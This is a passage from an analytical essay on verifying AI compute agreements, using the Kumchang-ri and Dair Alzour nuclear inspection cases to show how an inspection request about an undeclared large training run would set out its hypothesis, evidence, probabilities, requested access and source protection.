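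The suspicion about the site was a false alarm, but asking for the visit may still have been correct. The suspicion was threatening the whole 1994 agreement, so a clean result was valuable and *C* was lower than it looked. However, the visit could only test the suspicion about that site. Finding empty tunnels at Kumchang-ri could not rule out a secret uranium programme, and in October 2002 the United States confronted North Korea with evidence of one.

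About nine months passed between the newspaper reports and the visit. The same delay would matter more for AI. A half-built reactor leaves foundations and shielding that are hard to remove unnoticed, but nine months is plenty of time to empty a data centre and fill it with another owner's servers.

### Syria, 2007–2026

Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at Dair Alzour, in eastern Syria, in September 2007. Syria quickly cleared the rubble and put up another building. In April 2008, US officials released satellite images and photographs taken inside the original building. They expressed high confidence that the building was a nuclear reactor, built with North Korean help, but low confidence that it was part of a weapons programme, because they had not found a plant to extract plutonium. Giving each claim its own level of confidence was good practice.

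The bombing had already destroyed most of what an inspection could have found. Syria let IAEA inspectors visit once, in June 2008. Their samples contained a significant number of chemically processed uranium particles. Syria said the uranium came from Israeli missiles, which the agency thought unlikely given the particles' composition.

The American images and photographs came through governments hostile to Syria, and a skilled forger might have faked the interior views. The particles came from samples the agency took itself, so forgery could not explain them. Records of Syria's attempted purchases abroad added a third kind of evidence, though they probably came from some of the same governments. The clearing of the rubble was weaker evidence than it seemed, because a government might also hide the remains of a secret conventional weapons site.

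Syria refused further access, and Heinonen called in November 2010 for a special inspection of Dair Alzour and related locations. The agency did not request one. In 2011 it reported that the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared, and on 9 June the Board found Syria in non-compliance for building it in secret. The vote was 17 to 6, with 11 abstentions. The resolution would have failed if the Board had needed the same share of its members in favour as the test ban treaty requires, which would have been 21 of 35.

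The Board's finding did not get inspectors into the other sites. The European Union's *EU Statement at the IAEA Board of Governors on Syria* (2025) refers to agency visits to three related sites that began only in 2024. The government of Bashar al-Assad fell that December, and its successor agreed to cooperate.

In August 2026, IAEA inspectors at Dair Alzour confirmed that the newly excavated cooling system was consistent with a reactor, according to ABC News' *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says* (2026). They also broke through walls to reach a hidden store, where they verified about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal. The agency established that the former government had failed to report the reactor, a fuel plant and a storage site (ABC News' *UN report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour*, 2026). Rafael Grossi, the agency's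 head, said the work "validates the long-standing evaluation" of the reactor (Arms Control Today's *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA*, 2026). On 9 September the Board voted unanimously to end the investigation, almost two decades after it began (Liechtenstein, *UN nuclear watchdog board wraps up probe into Syria’s past*, 2026).

The combined evidence had therefore been right about the reactor, but it was a July 2026 letter from the new government that led inspectors to the uranium store. Pipes and metal were still there after 19 years, whereas AI inspectors who waited for a change of government would probably find an empty hall and no record of what the chips there had computed.

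### What the request should contain

An inspection request has to persuade governments that don't trust each other, and a skilled opponent will look for its weakest sentence. In the invented case, the request might contain the following.

| Part | What the analysts would write |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | A developer carried out a training run above 10²⁶ FLOP at the industrial site, between stated dates, and nobody declared it |
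| Indicators and their origins | The released model, which anyone can test; the power load and cooling equipment, counted as one item; the chip surplus, from customs records; one insider, whose account has no new details that analysts could check |
| Rival explanations | An ordinary data centre at the site and a distilled model; a secret run in a declared centre; rented computers abroad |
| Range of probabilities | 45% from a 2% prior and 17% from a 0.5% prior, or 29% and 9% if the chip surplus is weaker evidence than assumed |
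| What access would settle | How many chips the site has, when they arrived, who used them and for what |
| What members can see | Commercial satellite images, the model tests and the calculation; the insider's identity stays secret |

The hypothesis should name a site and a period, because inspectors can't test a claim as broad as "the state is training in secret" by visiting a building. The hypothesis should also leave out anything the request doesn't need, such as a claim that the government ordered the run. Then the request will still be correct if inspectors find that a company acted alone.

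The file should state where each indicator came from, because other governments may hold the same information. A council member who has heard about the site from an ally can then check whether the two reports share a source. The file should also mark which evidence the inspectorate collected itself, given North Korea's objection in 1993. If a suspected state could dismiss the whole file as a rival's invention, the inspectorate should collect some evidence of its own before going to the council, unless that would take months.

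The figures in the table range from well below the threshold to well above it. The inspectorate should state openly that the case for a visit depends on a prior above roughly 0.6 per cent, or 1.2 per cent with the weaker chip evidence, and explain why the analysts think 2 per cent is reasonable. If it prints only the 45 per cent figure, as some officials will want, the state's own experts can redo the calculation with a lower prior and accuse the inspectorate of hiding the result.

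The request should also give separate probabilities that the state carried out a secret run and that it did so at this site. If the first is 45 per cent, and there is a 75 per cent chance that any secret run was at this site, the second is about 34 per cent. The analysts can also work out in advance how much a clean visit would lower each figure. On the earlier assumptions, inspectors would miss a violation 40 per cent of the time, mostly because the run was somewhere else. Finding nothing would therefore lower the probability for the state from 45 to 25 per cent, and for the site from 34 to 9 per cent. That would end the case against the site but leave some suspicion of the state. Recording this before the visit protects both sides, because the state can't then claim complete vindication and its accusers can't demand a second search of the same site.

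The request should cover only the access needed to test the hypothesis. Inspectors need to count the chips, compare serial numbers with the trade records, read a year of electricity bills and speak to staff in private. They don't need to copy a model's weights. If they find 5,000 H100e that arrived last spring, the site can't have produced the released model. If they find 300,000 and no paying customers, the state will need to explain what the chips were used for. A site with plenty of chips and a few customers would be harder to judge, and inspectors would also need its usage logs. The request should ask the state to preserve those logs from the day it receives the request.

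Protecting sources will usually require a full version of the file and a public one. Without the insider's evidence, the combined ratio is 27, which raises a 2 per cent prior to 36 per cent, still above the threshold. The public version can therefore omit the insider, which is much safer than a vague reference that lets the state work out who talked. If a secret satellite first spotted the cooling equipment, the inspectorate can order a commercial image of the same place and show that instead. But it should record that the secret image prompted the order, so that nobody later counts the two as separate discoveries. A few experts from states that both sides accept could examine the full version and confirm that the public one does not overstate it.
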